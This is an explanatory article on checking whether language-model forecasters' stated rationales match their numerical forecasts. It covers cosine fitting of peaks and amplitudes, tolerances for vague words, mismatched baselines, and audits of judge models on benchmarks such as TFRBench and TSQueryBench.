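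Some forecasting systems are designed to describe a series without exact numbers or times, which leaves few stated values to check against the forecast. In *KAIROSAGENT*, Feng, Shan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe the future shape of a series, and a time series foundation model to turn that description and the history into numbers. The descriptions improved the forecasts, but the language model is prompted to avoid exact numbers and timestamps, partly because language models tend to get numbers wrong.

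### Measuring the features

For a daily cycle, one can fit a level, a slope, a cosine and a sine together:

y(t) = L + s(t − t̄) + a cos(2πt/P) + b sin(2πt/P)

Here t is the time in hours, t̄ is the middle of the window, P is the cycle length (24 hours), L is the level at t̄ and s is the slope per hour. A least-squares fit finds the L, s, a and b that minimise the sum of squared differences between this curve and the forecast.

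The cosine and sine together make a single wave with amplitude A and peak time p, because

A cos(2π(t − p)/P) = A cos(2πp/P) cos(2πt/P) + A sin(2πp/P) sin(2πt/P)

So a is A cos(2πp/P) and b is A sin(2πp/P), which gives

A = √(a² + b²)

p = (P/2π) × the angle of the point (a, b)

Most programming languages have a function for the angle, usually called atan2(b, a). If p comes out negative, add P.

*Cosinor-based rhythmometry* (Cornelissen, 2014) describes a version of this method, without the slope, that biologists use to study daily rhythms. It also works when the values are unevenly spaced. Cornelissen notes that finding the peak requires the signs of both coefficients. The ratio b/a is the same for (a, b) and (−a, −b), so an ordinary arctangent cannot distinguish a peak from the trough 12 hours away.

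Some software gives the peak as an angle, with 360° equal to 24 hours, so 15° is one hour. In Cornelissen's convention, the angle is negative. *Multiscale adaptive analysis of circadian rhythms and intradaily variability* explains that a phase measured from the start of a recording means little until one converts it to a time of day. If a forecast starts at 06:00 and the fitted peak comes 13 hours later, the peak is at 19:00.

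Clock times wrap around at midnight, so the error in the peak time is the shorter way around the clock. With p for the measured time and q for the stated one,

error = min(|p − q|, P − |p − q|)

For 23:00 and 01:00, |p − q| is 22 hours, so the error is 2 hours.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes "about 20 either side of 100, peaking near 20:00, no trend" and then gives these values:

| Hour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
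|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 94 | 88 | 94 | 106 | 112 | 106 |

Collecting six values 4 hours apart is a classic design in research on daily rhythms. Cornelissen describes experiments in which researchers treated animals at one of six times of day and fitted a 24-hour cosine to the number that survived.

The joint fit gives L = 100, s = 0, a = −6 and b = −10.39, and the curve passes through all six values. The amplitude is √(36 + 108) = 12. The point (−6, −10.39) is at an angle of 240°, which is two thirds of a 24-hour cycle, so the peak is at 16:00. Taking the arctangent of b/a without accounting for the signs of a and b would give 60°, or 04:00, when the forecast is at its lowest.

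| Claim | Stated | Measured | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 5 | Pass |
| Amplitude | 20 | 12 | 4 | Fail |
| Peak time | 20:00 | 16:00 | 2 hours | Fail |
| Trend | None | 0 per hour | 5 over the day | Pass |

All four claims are checkable and two pass, so coverage is 100% and the pass rate is 50%.

Fitting only a straight line would give the wrong trend. The line rises by about 1.03 per hour, or nearly 25 over a day, because the low values come early in the window and the high values late. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the slope has a p-value of about 0.04. Feng and colleagues give their language model 23 statistical tools for examining the history, and the trend tool fits this kind of line. That does little harm over a long history with many cycles, but it would be a poor way to check a one-day forecast.

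The joint fit can also be misleading over a single day, because a slope and a sine wave look similar over that span and changing one value can shift part of the fit from one to the other. If the last value were 112 instead of 106, the slope would be about 0.41 per hour, or nearly 10 over the day, and the amplitude would fall from 12 to 9.9. Forecasts that cover several cycles are less affected. For a one-day forecast, it may be better to measure the trend by comparing the day's average with the previous day's.

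Ignoring a real trend causes the opposite mistake. In one example from Rechtorík and colleagues, a model was asked which of two series had the larger cycle, and it estimated each amplitude as half the distance between the highest and lowest values. This doesn't separate the cycle from the trend, a flaw their judge model identified. Adding a rise of 1 per hour to the six values above gives 94, 92, 102, 118, 128 and 126. Half the range is now 18, which would be accepted as "about 20", although the cycle's amplitude is still 12.

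A trend can also change when the highest value occurs. With a rise of 2 per hour, the values are 94, 96, 110, 130, 144 and 146, and the highest is at 20:00. "Peaking near 20:00" then describes the forecast correctly, but not the daily cycle within it. A planner who reads that demand will peak at 20:00 presumably cares about the highest value, so it is the natural one to check. The fitted peak better suits a claim about the usual daily pattern.

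These choices are easy to get wrong, so it is safer to write and test the measuring functions once than to have a model write new code for each rationale. When Rechtorík and colleagues gave models access to the data only through code, their judge found that about a quarter of the answers used a suitable general strategy but the wrong method or threshold.

### Peaks that a cosine doesn't fit

A cosine rises and falls at the same rate and spends as much time above its level as below it, but many real cycles don't. Suppose a forecast is 100 at every hour of the day except 19:00, when it is 160. A fitted level and cosine correctly put the peak at 19:00 but give an amplitude of only 5, while half the range is 30.

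The share of the variation that the fit accounts for gives a warning of this:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences from the curve) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

It is about 9% for the spike and 100% for the six values in the worked example. A checker could require a minimum, say 80%, before relying on a fitted amplitude.

Adding shorter waves can improve the fit. Cornelissen reports that researchers often describe blood pressure with a 24-hour and a 12-hour cosine, which can follow the drop during sleep, the sharper rise after waking and the slow evening decline. One can then find the peak and trough by evaluating the fitted curve at every minute, since the peak can no longer be calculated from a single pair (a, b). Each extra wave adds two coefficients, so short forecasts can't support many. A level, a slope and two waves have six coefficients, enough to fit all six values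 in the worked example exactly, whatever they were.

A single cosine is even worse for a day with two peaks. If a forecast has equal, narrow peaks at 08:00 and 18:00, the fitted peak is at 13:00, when demand may be in a dip. If the peaks are at 08:00 and 20:00, they are half a day apart and the fitted 24-hour wave has an amplitude of zero. Finding the peaks directly works better here. One of the tools that Feng and colleagues use counts a value as a peak of support n if it is larger than the n values on each side. With hourly data and n = 3, a peak must be higher than every other value within three hours of it. "A morning peak and a higher evening peak" can then be checked as three claims: there is a peak in the morning window, there is a peak in the evening window, and the evening peak is higher.

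The hour of the highest value can also be due to chance. Suppose the values from 17:00 to 20:00 are 571, 569, 570 and 572 megawatts. The highest is at 20:00, but it is only 1 megawatt above the value at 17:00, and their order might easily be reversed in another sample. One can smooth the forecast with a three-hour average first, or accept any hour whose value is within 1% of the highest. Rounded forecasts often have ties, so it helps to record both the first and the last time at which the highest value occurs.

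If the forecast is almost flat, the fit still returns a peak time, but that time is meaningless. Cornelissen tests whether the amplitude is distinguishable from zero before interpreting the timing. If a forecast's amplitude is not, a claim that it peaks at 19:00 should fail because there is no peak, rather than be excluded as uncheckable. The same applies to a flat median forecast.

People use "amplitude" to mean either half the swing, which is the strict meaning, or the full swing, which Cornelissen calls the double amplitude. Even technical writing can blur the two. *RCAN1 knockout and overexpression recapitulate an ensemble of rest-activity and circadian disruptions* describes amplitude as the "oscillatory range" but defines it as the maximum minus the midline. If the model in the worked example had written "an amplitude of about 24", its forecast would fail under the strict meaning and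 pass under the loose one. The rest of the rationale may settle which is meant, for instance by giving a range of 88 to 112. Otherwise, it is best to choose one meaning for all rationales and report how many results would change under the other. Accepting whichever meaning passes would make agreement by chance more likely.

### Tolerances and vague words

In the worked example, the 2-hour tolerance on the peak time was half the gap between values. A tighter one would make little sense when the peak time is read directly from the highest value, because the forecast has no values between 16:00 and 20:00. A percentage tolerance needs a stated base. If "within 10%" means 10% of the level, which is 100 here, the tolerance is 10 and an amplitude of 12 would pass as "about 20". Any single tolerance is partly arbitrary, so the pass rate is worth reporting at two or three tolerances.

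Many claims contain no number, but the history can supply thresholds for words such as "sharp" and "usual". To check "a sharp rise after 16:00", one can list every hour-to-hour rise in the past two weeks and count a rise as sharp if it is larger than 90% of them. To check "well below usual highs", one can compare the forecast high with the highest value of each past day. If these daily highs have a median of 560 megawatts and 90% of them are above 530, the claim passes for a forecast high of 515 but fails for 540, which is below the median but within the ordinary range.

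Words for time are vague too. In *Truth-Conditional Captioning of Time Series Data*, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) made synthetic series with a rise or fall at the beginning, middle or end. They defined these as the first 40% of the series, the part from 30% to 70%, and the last 40%. In a forecast from midnight to midnight, the beginning would last until 09:36 and the middle would start at 07:12. This overlap is sensible because a rise at 08:00 could be in either.

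They also trained a model to learn what people mean by such words. They collected 5,700 short captions for 1,900 stock price series of 12 values each. In a sample of 100 series, 48% of the descriptions were about a rise or fall, 20% about a maximum, minimum, peak or trough, 12% about volatility and 10% about how the end compared with the start. Nearly all of these claims can be checked by calculation.

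Their system, TRUCE, learns small programs made of two parts. One part responds to a pattern, such as an increase, and the other to a location, such as the beginning. For "increases at the beginning", the logical form is

there is a time i such that INCREASE(xᵢ) and BEGIN(i)

Each part gives a number between 0 and 1 at every time step. The program multiplies the two numbers at each step and converts the results into a single score, also between 0 and 1, for whether the pattern holds. TRUCE then chooses a high-scoring program and generates a caption from the program alone. On the stock data, human raters judged 88.4% of its captions correct, compared with 65.9% for the best of the ordinary neural networks. When the researchers also gave the caption generator the series itself, TRUCE's figure fell to 69%.

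TRUCE generates text from numbers and doesn't check existing text, but it contains most of what a checker would need. During training, a separate network infers which program a human caption corresponds to. One could apply such a network to a sentence in a rationale and run the inferred program on the forecast values.

A score between 0 and 1 suits words that have no sharp boundary. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, offers a way to calculate one by hand. Ronald Yager proposed fuzzy linguistic summaries of data in the 1980s, and Janusz Kacprzyk and colleagues later applied them to time series. The truth of "most evening values are high" is

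T = μ_most( (1/n) Σ μ_high(yᵢ) )

where μ_high(yᵢ) is the degree to which the value yᵢ is high, and μ_most is the degree to which a proportion counts as most. Suppose that, judging by the history, 500 megawatts is not high at all, 560 is fully high, and the degree increases evenly in between. Evening values of 515, 545, 560, 572, 530 and 500 are then high to the degrees 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.58. A common definition of "most" is 0 for proportions r up to 0.3, 1 from 0.8 upwards, and 2r − 0.6 in between. So the sentence is true to degree 0.57.

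With a fixed cutoff, the result would depend heavily on the value chosen. Three of the six values are high if the cutoff is 540 megawatts, so the claim fails, but lowering it to 525 makes a fourth value high and the claim passes. The fuzzy version still requires someone to choose the 500 and the 560, but a small change in either changes the result only slightly.

### Scoring the tone of a whole text

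Economists often score the tone of a whole document rather than its individual claims. Clements and Reade did this for the Bank of England's Inflation Reports from 1997 to 2018, which contain numerical forecasts of inflation and economic growth alongside tens of thousands of words. They scored common words as positive (+1), negative (−1) or neutral (0). A word such as "really" doubles the score of the next word, "slightly" halves it and "not" reverses it. They then divided the total by the number of sentences to get the report's sentiment.

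The method can get the direction of a claim wrong. It scores "Employment has recovered somewhat but unemployment remains elevated" at +1.5, with half a point for "recovered somewhat" and a full point for "elevated", although elevated unemployment is bad news. A claim-by-claim check that first records which quantity each word describes would get the direction right.

Clements and Reade converted the sentiment into a forecast, using its relationship with growth or inflation over the previous ten quarters, so that they could compare it with the Bank's numbers. The Bank's forecasts were more accurate than the sentiment-based ones. But for growth in the current quarter and the next, sentiment helped predict the errors in the Bank's numbers, which suggests that the text contained information the numbers lacked. They found nothing similar for inflation. The growth result is tentative because testing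 eight horizons made a false positive more likely, and because they measured the relationship on the same data they used to estimate it.

The researchers didn't set out to test whether the text and numbers agree, and they see no reason to expect them to match. Forecasters may be more candid in words, or may mention a possibility that seems too speculative for the numbers. The same could apply to a language model. If its stated reasoning includes a warning that a storm might raise demand but its point forecast doesn't change, the two don't necessarily contradict each other.

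### How much agreement would occur by chance

Suppose a model forecasts demand for 100 days, and 90 of its forecasts peak in the evening. Every rationale includes the words "demand will peak in the evening". The pass rate is 90%, but the model could have generated the rationales without using any information from the forecasts.

The mismatched baseline exposes this. It is the pass rate when each rationale is paired with the forecast from a different sample. Let rᵢⱼ be the pass rate of rationale i's claims when the checker measures them in forecast j. For n samples,

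matched = (1/n) Σ rᵢᵢ

mismatched = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ rᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

For the generic rationales, both figures are 90%, so they fit their own forecasts no better than any others. Suppose another model's rationales give a particular hour for each day, with a matched rate of 70% and a mismatched rate of 25%. Its pass rate is lower, but its rationales are much more informative about the forecasts they accompany.

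A caption can be judged correct even if it was written for a different series. In one of their comparison methods, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave each series the human caption of the most similar series in the training data. Raters judged 47.2% of these captions correct for the stock prices and 71% for the simpler synthetic series. Random pairing would probably have done worse, since these captions came from similar series, but TRUCE's 88.4% still looks less remarkable next to 47.2% than it does alone.

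Lenient grading makes the problem worse. Feng and colleagues had a judge model decide whether each description of a series' future shape was broadly consistent with what happened. On climate data, their own system passed 98.1% of the time. When the judge instead graded trend, periodicity, variability and overall shape separately, allowing half marks, the same system scored 72.4 out of 100. Both tests compared the text with the actual outcome rather than a forecast, but the same problem applies. Without also scoring descriptions against series they weren't written for, we can't tell how often a cautious description of another climate series would have passed.

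A partner forecast for a different town may make the test too easy, because a rationale that mentions 500 megawatts won't match a town that uses 5,000, however generic the rest of the rationale is. Partners from the same town, weekday and season make a fairer comparison.

The strictest test compares each rationale with forecasts from other samples of the same prompt. Suppose a model produces 20 rationales and forecasts from one history, and some rationales put the peak at 17:00 and others at 19:00. If the forecasts didn't depend on the rationales, each rationale would fit the other forecasts as well as its own, apart from chance. If rationales fit their own forecasts clearly more often, the forecast is varying with the rationale while the history stays the same. This is evidence of dependence as well as agreement, provided that the model wrote the rationale first and did no hidden thinking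 before it. The test doesn't show which words affected the forecast, and it is uninformative if all 20 rationales name the same hour.

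## What have audits of forecasters' explanations found?

A rationale such as "demand should ease after the holiday, although the evenings will stay busy" doesn't specify hours or amounts, so it is hard to check by calculation. Researchers usually give text like this to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

### How a judge model grades

The judge's prompt contains the rationale, the forecast and a rubric that defines each score. It may also contain information the forecaster never had, such as the actual outcome, and this can affect the grades. The judge can grade one forecast at a time, or compare two and choose the better one.

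Most judges reply with a whole number. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, used a method called G-Eval, which averages the possible scores and weights each by the probability the judge gives it:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the judge puts 70% on a score of 4 and 30% on a score of 3, the result is 3.7.

Lukassen and colleagues had three language models write 660 explanations of other models' forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Some prompts included attributions, which are numerical estimates of how much each input, such as last week's use, moved the forecast. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then graded the explanations. One criterion, accuracy, was meant to measure faithfulness to the attributions. Explanations written with attributions averaged 4.57 or 4.53, depending on the attribution method, and those written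 without them averaged 4.49. Since the models that wrote the latter weren't given any attributions, the scores presumably reflect something other than faithfulness.

Judges also tend to give higher grades to longer answers and to answers from their own model family. Lukassen and colleagues limited explanations to 200 words and averaged the two judges' grades. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the judges, also wrote the explanations that scored highest, and averaging reduces but does not remove a judge's bias towards its own answers.

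### TFRBench's scores

Researchers at Google and the University of Kentucky published TFRBench in April 2026. Its ten datasets cover solar power in Alabama, individual customers' electricity use, car-part sales, pasta sales at an Italian grocery store, cloud server workloads (Bitbrains), visits to Wikipedia pages, freeway traffic around San Francisco, New York taxi trips, and the share prices of Amazon and Apple. In most tasks, a model receives 96 past values and forecasts the next 96. In the share-price tasks, it receives 14 days of data and forecasts the next 7.

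In the main setting, the model writes its reasoning and then its forecast. Gemini 3 Pro grades both, and its prompt includes the actual outcome and a reference rationale. It gives four scores from 1 to 5. Domain relevance measures whether the reasoning uses terms and logic that suit the subject. Forecasting correctness measures whether the reasoning identifies the right trend and seasonality. Event relevance measures whether the events it mentions are real and relevant. Logic-to-Number Consistency, which measures agreement, has this rubric:

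| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The text and the numbers are opposites |
| 2 | The text describes shapes that are not in the numbers |
| 3 | The direction matches but the size is off |
| 4 | The numbers generally follow the text |
| 5 | The numbers translate the text precisely |

The next table gives average consistency, followed by average forecasting correctness, for three of the five main language models that Ahamed and colleagues tested.

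| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 4.53 / 2.32 | 4.88 / 3.21 | 3.36 / 3.06 |
| Electricity | 4.59 / 2.77 | 4.77 / 3.17 | 3.17 / 2.05 |
| Car parts | 4.18 / 2.66 | 4.95 / 2.90 | 3.38 / 2.68 |
| Pasta sales | 4.73 / 2.97 | 4.34 / 2.88 | 3.65 / 2.61 |
| Bitbrains | 3.85 / 2.57 | 4.88 / 3.45 | 2.51 / 2.78 |
| Wikipedia visits | 4.69 / 2.83 | 4.90 / 3.17 | 3.73 / 2.33 |
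| Freeway traffic | 4.58 / 1.95 | 4.84 / 2.48 | 3.59 / 2.25 |
| Taxi trips | 4.36 / 1.92 | 4.87 / 2.68 | 2.77 / 2.30 |
| Amazon shares | 3.21 / 1.49 | 3.98 / 1.83 | 3.97 / 2.01 |
| Apple shares | 3.38 / 1.56 | 3.82 / 1.84 | 3.79 / 2.08 |

Consistency is higher than correctness in 29 of the 30 pairs. On Electricity, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.59 for consistency but only 2.77 for correctness. Its numbers closely matched its text, but the text was a mediocre account of future demand. Its MASE was 2.85, meaning its average error was nearly three times the average error of a simple repeat-the-past forecast on the historical data.

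One printed example concerns Amazon's share price in March 1998. In its explanation, the model predicted a quiet period with perhaps a small fall in price and a daily volume of 150 to 200 million shares. Its numerical forecast had prices drifting sideways and down, with volume between 145 and 195 million. The judge gave it 5 for consistency. It got 2 for correctness because the price rose and volume reached 273 million. It also got 2 for event relevance, partly because it didn't predict news that broke on 19 and 20 March, several days after its data ended.

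Vague text may make a high consistency score easier to get. On Electricity, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.32 for domain relevance, where a 2 means vague language without domain terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.81 for domain relevance but only 3.17 for consistency. Vagueness can't fully account for high consistency scores, because Gemini 3 Pro scored well on both measures. A mismatched baseline would help settle this, but Ahamed and colleagues don't report one.

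High consistency is not automatic. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, averaged 1.31 on Solar and 1.93 on car parts.

### When the model also predicts events

In another setting, the model gets search results about events during the historical period, predicts later events, and then makes its forecast. On Bitbrains, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency from 3.85 to 1.32 and raised its MASE from 1.20 to 6.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency fell from 2.51 to 1.54, and its MASE rose from 0.94 to 5.47.

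Ahamed and colleagues explain that internal processes, not news, drive cloud workloads, so looking for events leads the model to invent a story. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in other ways. The ordinary reasoning prompt tells the model to check that its forecast has the right order of magnitude, and the event prompt doesn't. Forecast errors on Bitbrains run to tens of thousands of units, so a mistake in scale could produce both a huge error and numbers that don't match the stated reasoning. The judge also sees the actual outcome, so it may give a very inaccurate forecast a low score for consistency too.

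Forecasts can become more accurate while their consistency scores fall. On Electricity, predicting events cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's MASE from 2.85 to 1.33, but its consistency score fell from 4.59 to 3.20. A planner who chose between the two versions by consistency score would have picked the less accurate forecasts.

### Does writing the reasoning help?

Ahamed and colleagues also asked the models for numbers alone. This table gives the MASE for Gemini 3 Pro, the newest language model they tested as a forecaster, and for Chronos-2, a time series foundation model that writes no reasoning.

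| Dataset | Gemini 3 Pro, numbers only | With reasoning | With predicted events | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.037 | 0.834 | 1.038 | 0.684 |
| Electricity | 1.180 | 1.070 | 1.040 | 1.177 |
| Car parts | 0.821 | 0.672 | 0.646 | 0.425 |
| Pasta sales | 0.910 | 0.798 | 0.877 | 0.742 |
| Bitbrains | 0.872 | 0.859 | 1.123 | 0.701 |
| Wikipedia visits | 0.851 | 0.775 | 0.899 | 0.679 |
| Freeway traffic | 0.831 | 1.077 | 1.431 | 0.664 |
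| Taxi trips | 0.677 | 1.147 | 1.010 | 0.790 |
| Amazon shares | 0.715 | 1.114 | 0.701 | 0.821 |
| Apple shares | 0.838 | 1.178 | 0.750 | 0.936 |

Reasoning made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate on six datasets and less accurate on four. On Amazon shares, it raised the model's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) from 0.715 to 1.114. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate with reasoning on eight of the ten datasets.

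Ahamed and colleagues attribute the losses on share prices to "narrative bias", in which a model invents a causal story and forecasts accordingly. In their example, from July 2010, Gemini 3 Pro found a seven-step cycle in Amazon's share price, dismissed some zeros in the trend data as an artifact, and forecast a stable price. The price then fell sharply after an earnings report. The reasoning did not help, but a model that wrote no reasoning might have made the same forecast.

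These comparisons show that asking for reasoning can make forecasts better or worse, but not that the content of the reasoning caused the change. The numbers-only prompt also tells the model to treat the task as pattern completion and answer quickly, while the reasoning prompt encourages it to use precomputed features of the series. The researchers left reasoning models on their default settings, so a model could have worked out its forecast in hidden thinking before it wrote the rationale.

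### The claim that the reasoning is "causally effective"

TFRBench says in its abstract that its evaluation confirms the reasoning is "causally effective". This claim is about the reference rationales, not those the tested models wrote. When language models received the reference rationales, the share of forecasts with a MASE below 1 rose from 40.2% to 56.6% on average, and from 30.7% to 70.4% on Solar.

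Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the reference rationales in a loop:

1. It searches the web for events in both the historical period and the period to forecast.
2. It drafts a plan and searches for evidence that the plan's assumptions are right or wrong.
3. It writes several revised plans.
4. A separate call turns each plan, together with the history, into numbers.
5. The system computes each forecast's error against the actual outcome and picks the best candidate.
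6. If that candidate's MASE is 1 or more, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The researchers kept a rationale only if a verifier model scored it at least 4 out of 5 and its forecast had a MASE below 1. They discarded 83.9% of the 103,660 candidates.

The 56.6% therefore mostly measures how often this search succeeded. TFRBench lists the number of series in each dataset and the number for which the loop found a rationale worth keeping. That share was 70.4% on Solar (193 of 274 series) and averaged 56.6% over the ten datasets. The loop tried more than ten candidates per series on average and used the actual outcome to choose among them, so some of the gain would have appeared even if the rationales had only added random variation to the forecasts.

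Ahamed and colleagues reject the idea that luck explains the results. On Solar, the cumulative success rate rose from 39.1% after one round to 70.4% after three and 88.0% after six, and they say luck would have made it oscillate or level off early. But a cumulative rate can't fall. If every round had an independent 39.1% chance of success, the rate would be

after three rounds: 1 − 0.609³ = 77%

after six rounds: 1 − 0.609⁶ = 95%

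Real retries would do somewhat worse than this, because the series that fail the first time tend to be harder. The observed rates are about what repeated guessing could produce, so they are not evidence that the feedback helped.

The rationales also draw on knowledge of the future. According to the reference rationale for the Amazon example from July 2010, investors will react badly to the earnings report of 22 July and the price will fall from $6.00 to about $5.30 at the next day's opening. Nobody could have worked that out from the price history. The fact-checking step may have found news reports of the fall. An audit by Ahamed and colleagues found that only 0.32% of the events in the reference rationales started after the forecast window ended. This doesn't rule out events inside the window, which are also in the future when the forecast is made.

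They defend the use of future events with a test on 100 cases. Telling ordinary models about the coming events lowered the average MASE only from 1.78 to 1.76 and raised the average judge score only from 3.08 to 3.11. This is reasonable evidence that a list of events is not the main advantage of the reference rationales. But the test doesn't address the selection by outcome, and a list of events is much less informative than a plan that gives the next day's opening price.

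An appendix has better evidence that the forecasts depend on the plans. It contains five nearly identical candidate plans for Apple's share price in November 1983. Each has the price levelling off after a recent fall, a shock from the bombing of the US Senate on 7 November, and trading volume falling back from a recent spike. The system made all five forecasts from the same history by always choosing the most probable next token, so the differences between them presumably came from the wording of the plans, although commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even then. The MASE ranged from 0.106 to 1.859. Two of the forecasts had massive new spikes in volume, which the verifier marked as contradicting the plan. Small changes in wording apparently changed the numbers a great deal, but not in the direction that the words described.

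Even this evidence comes from a system in which one call writes a plan and another turns it into numbers, so it doesn't show that an ordinary model's forecast depends on the rationale it writes for itself. In a lay summary for the conference where they presented the work, Ahamed and colleagues make the weaker claim that better reasoning is "strongly associated" with better forecasts. The judge could see the actual outcome, which would create some of that association by itself, and more capable models are likely to both reason and forecast better.

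### How far can the judges be trusted?

Ahamed and colleagues compared grades from the verifier in the loop with those of three human experts on 20 samples and found a correlation of 0.70. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.87. The comparison did not include the judge that graded the tested models. The verifier's scores also partly measure accuracy, because its prompt includes the forecast's MASE and limits the best scores to forecasts with low values.

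The experts' own scores are more informative. Their average score for consistency was 4.07 for samples the loop kept and 3.78 for those it discarded. For forecasting correctness, the averages were 3.88 and 2.72. The experts evidently thought the discarded forecasts fitted their rationales almost as well as the kept ones did.

In another check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 100 summaries of rationales, half of which had led to good forecasts. It gave at least 4 to 98% of that half and at most 2 to all the others. Ahamed and colleagues describe this grading as blind. Such a clear split is surprising if Claude was given only the text, because the human experts rated kept and discarded samples much more alike. The split would be easy to explain if the grading used the verifier's usual prompt, which includes the MASE.

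The main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, might favour its own family. Across the ten datasets, it gave itself an average consistency score of 4.62, compared with 4.21 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.85 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest average for domain relevance, so it doesn't favour Gemini models on every measure. Claude 4.5 acted as a second judge on part of the benchmark, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with Gemini's. That correlation is for the sum of all four scores, so the judges' consistency scores could still differ. Having Claude regrade consistency alone, or calculating the stated features, would be a more direct test.

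*SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method and avoided two of these problems. SEER is a forecasting system that retrieves news and learns from its past errors. The judge, Grok 4.20, came from a different family than the Claude and Gemini models it graded, and it was not given the actual numbers. It compared pairs of forecasts and their reasoning on four dimensions, including Logic-to-Number Consistency. It rated SEER above a simpler system with basic news retrieval in 55.6% of cases, below it in 16.9%, and tied with it in the rest. For Claude Opus 4.8, SEER was rated higher in 71.8% of cases and lower in 7.9%. These results combine all four dimensions, so they don't show whether SEER's numbers fit its text any better than the simpler system's do.

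Judges can prefer reasoning that doesn't improve the forecast. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of SEER without its store of learned causal knowledge. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, this version was 1.5% less accurate than basic retrieval on average, but the judge preferred its reasoning, and its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 32.5 percentage points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 2.6% more accurate, but the judge had almost no preference. The full system was more accurate and preferred with all four models, so the mismatch doesn't always occur.

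Judging an explanation of a time series also requires reading numbers correctly. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 500 synthetic series. Each series came with a question and three explanations, of which one was correct, one was partly correct, with the right pattern but numbers off by up to 15%, and one was incorrect. For a series with a spike, the correct explanation gave a rise of 451.5%, while the partly correct one gave 470.4%. Six models picked the best of the three and, in a separate task, graded each explanation on its own using the same three labels. They also wrote their own explanations, which a person graded.

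| Model | Writing a correct explanation | Picking the best of three | Grading one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. Part of the gap comes from the test, because guessing scores 33% on both judging tasks but almost nothing on writing. Llama and Haiku scored close to chance when they graded each explanation on its own. The models could also have recognized the wrong explanations by their style, since the researchers made them wordy and hedged while the correct ones followed short templates. A judge that ruled out the wrong explanation by its style and then guessed between the other two would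 pick the best one half the time, and three of the six models did about that well.

Most of these judges are small or old, and stronger models probably do better. But even the best one misgraded more than a quarter of single explanations. It has only 8 billion parameters, so size was a poor guide to accuracy. It therefore makes sense to test a judge model on explanations with known errors before using it. Ahamed and colleagues ran a similar test on their verifier by planting errors, such as made-up events, in 50 reference rationales. The average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34, but those errors were much cruder than a slightly wrong percentage.

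### Flattening and shuffling the history

*Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) directly measures grounding, which is whether the rationale's claims about the past data are true. None of TFRBench's four scores does this. The audit covers four systems built to answer questions about time series: TimeOmni-1, TimeOmni-VL, ChatTS and Time-MQA. Its benchmark, COMMON-TSQA, has 2,600 questions from existing test sets, and 605 of the questions ask for a forecast. The others ask the system to detect anomalies, recognise patterns, compare series, diagnose causes or choose an action.

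The researchers first tested whether the systems use the data at all by altering the series in six ways and keeping the question the same. This table gives the forecasting MASE, always measured against the original outcome.

| Input series | TimeOmni-1 | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.74 | 2.26 | 2.65 |
| Values in random order | 1.93 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
| Every value replaced by the average | 1.32 | 2.11 | 2.60 |
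| Random noise with the same average and spread | 2.06 | 2.26 | 3.29 |
| Zeros | 7.24 | 12.71 | 13.22 |
| No series | 17.42 | 38.24 | 38.55 |
| A series from another question | 26.85 | 23.38 | 36.11 |

(ChatTS produced no forecasts that the researchers could score.)

All three systems have a MASE well above 1 even with the original data. Shuffling the history barely affects Time-MQA's accuracy, and flattening it makes all three systems more accurate. The systems clearly use the general level of the series, because their errors become enormous without it. They seem to benefit little from the order of the values, although it contains the trend and the daily cycle that a rationale would normally cite.

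Flattening helps because it moves the forecasts toward a constant at the historical average, which on these series is often a safer guess than the systems' forecasts from the full data. Suppose a system writes "the evening peak will continue" and forecasts an evening peak. If its forecasts are just as accurate with the hours scrambled, the stated pattern contributes little to their accuracy. Individual forecasts may still change even when average accuracy stays about the same. In pattern recognition, TimeOmni-VL's accuracy was about 58% with the series and 59% without it, but 48% of its answers were different.

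An answer counted as wrong after such a change may be correct for the new data. For example, if both series in a question are flat, neither has the larger range. On comparison questions where the correct answer had changed and could be recomputed exactly, TimeOmni-1 gave the new answer 78.9% of the time and the old one 15.0%. Time-MQA gave the new answer 50.8% of the time and the old one 18.0%. These systems respond to the data, at least on simple comparisons.

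### True premises, valid steps and matching conclusions

Chen and colleagues then audited the rationales that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL wrote for the unaltered series. GPT-5.6 Sol split each rationale into individual claims about the data and checked them against the numbers. The data supported 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest were false or impossible to verify.

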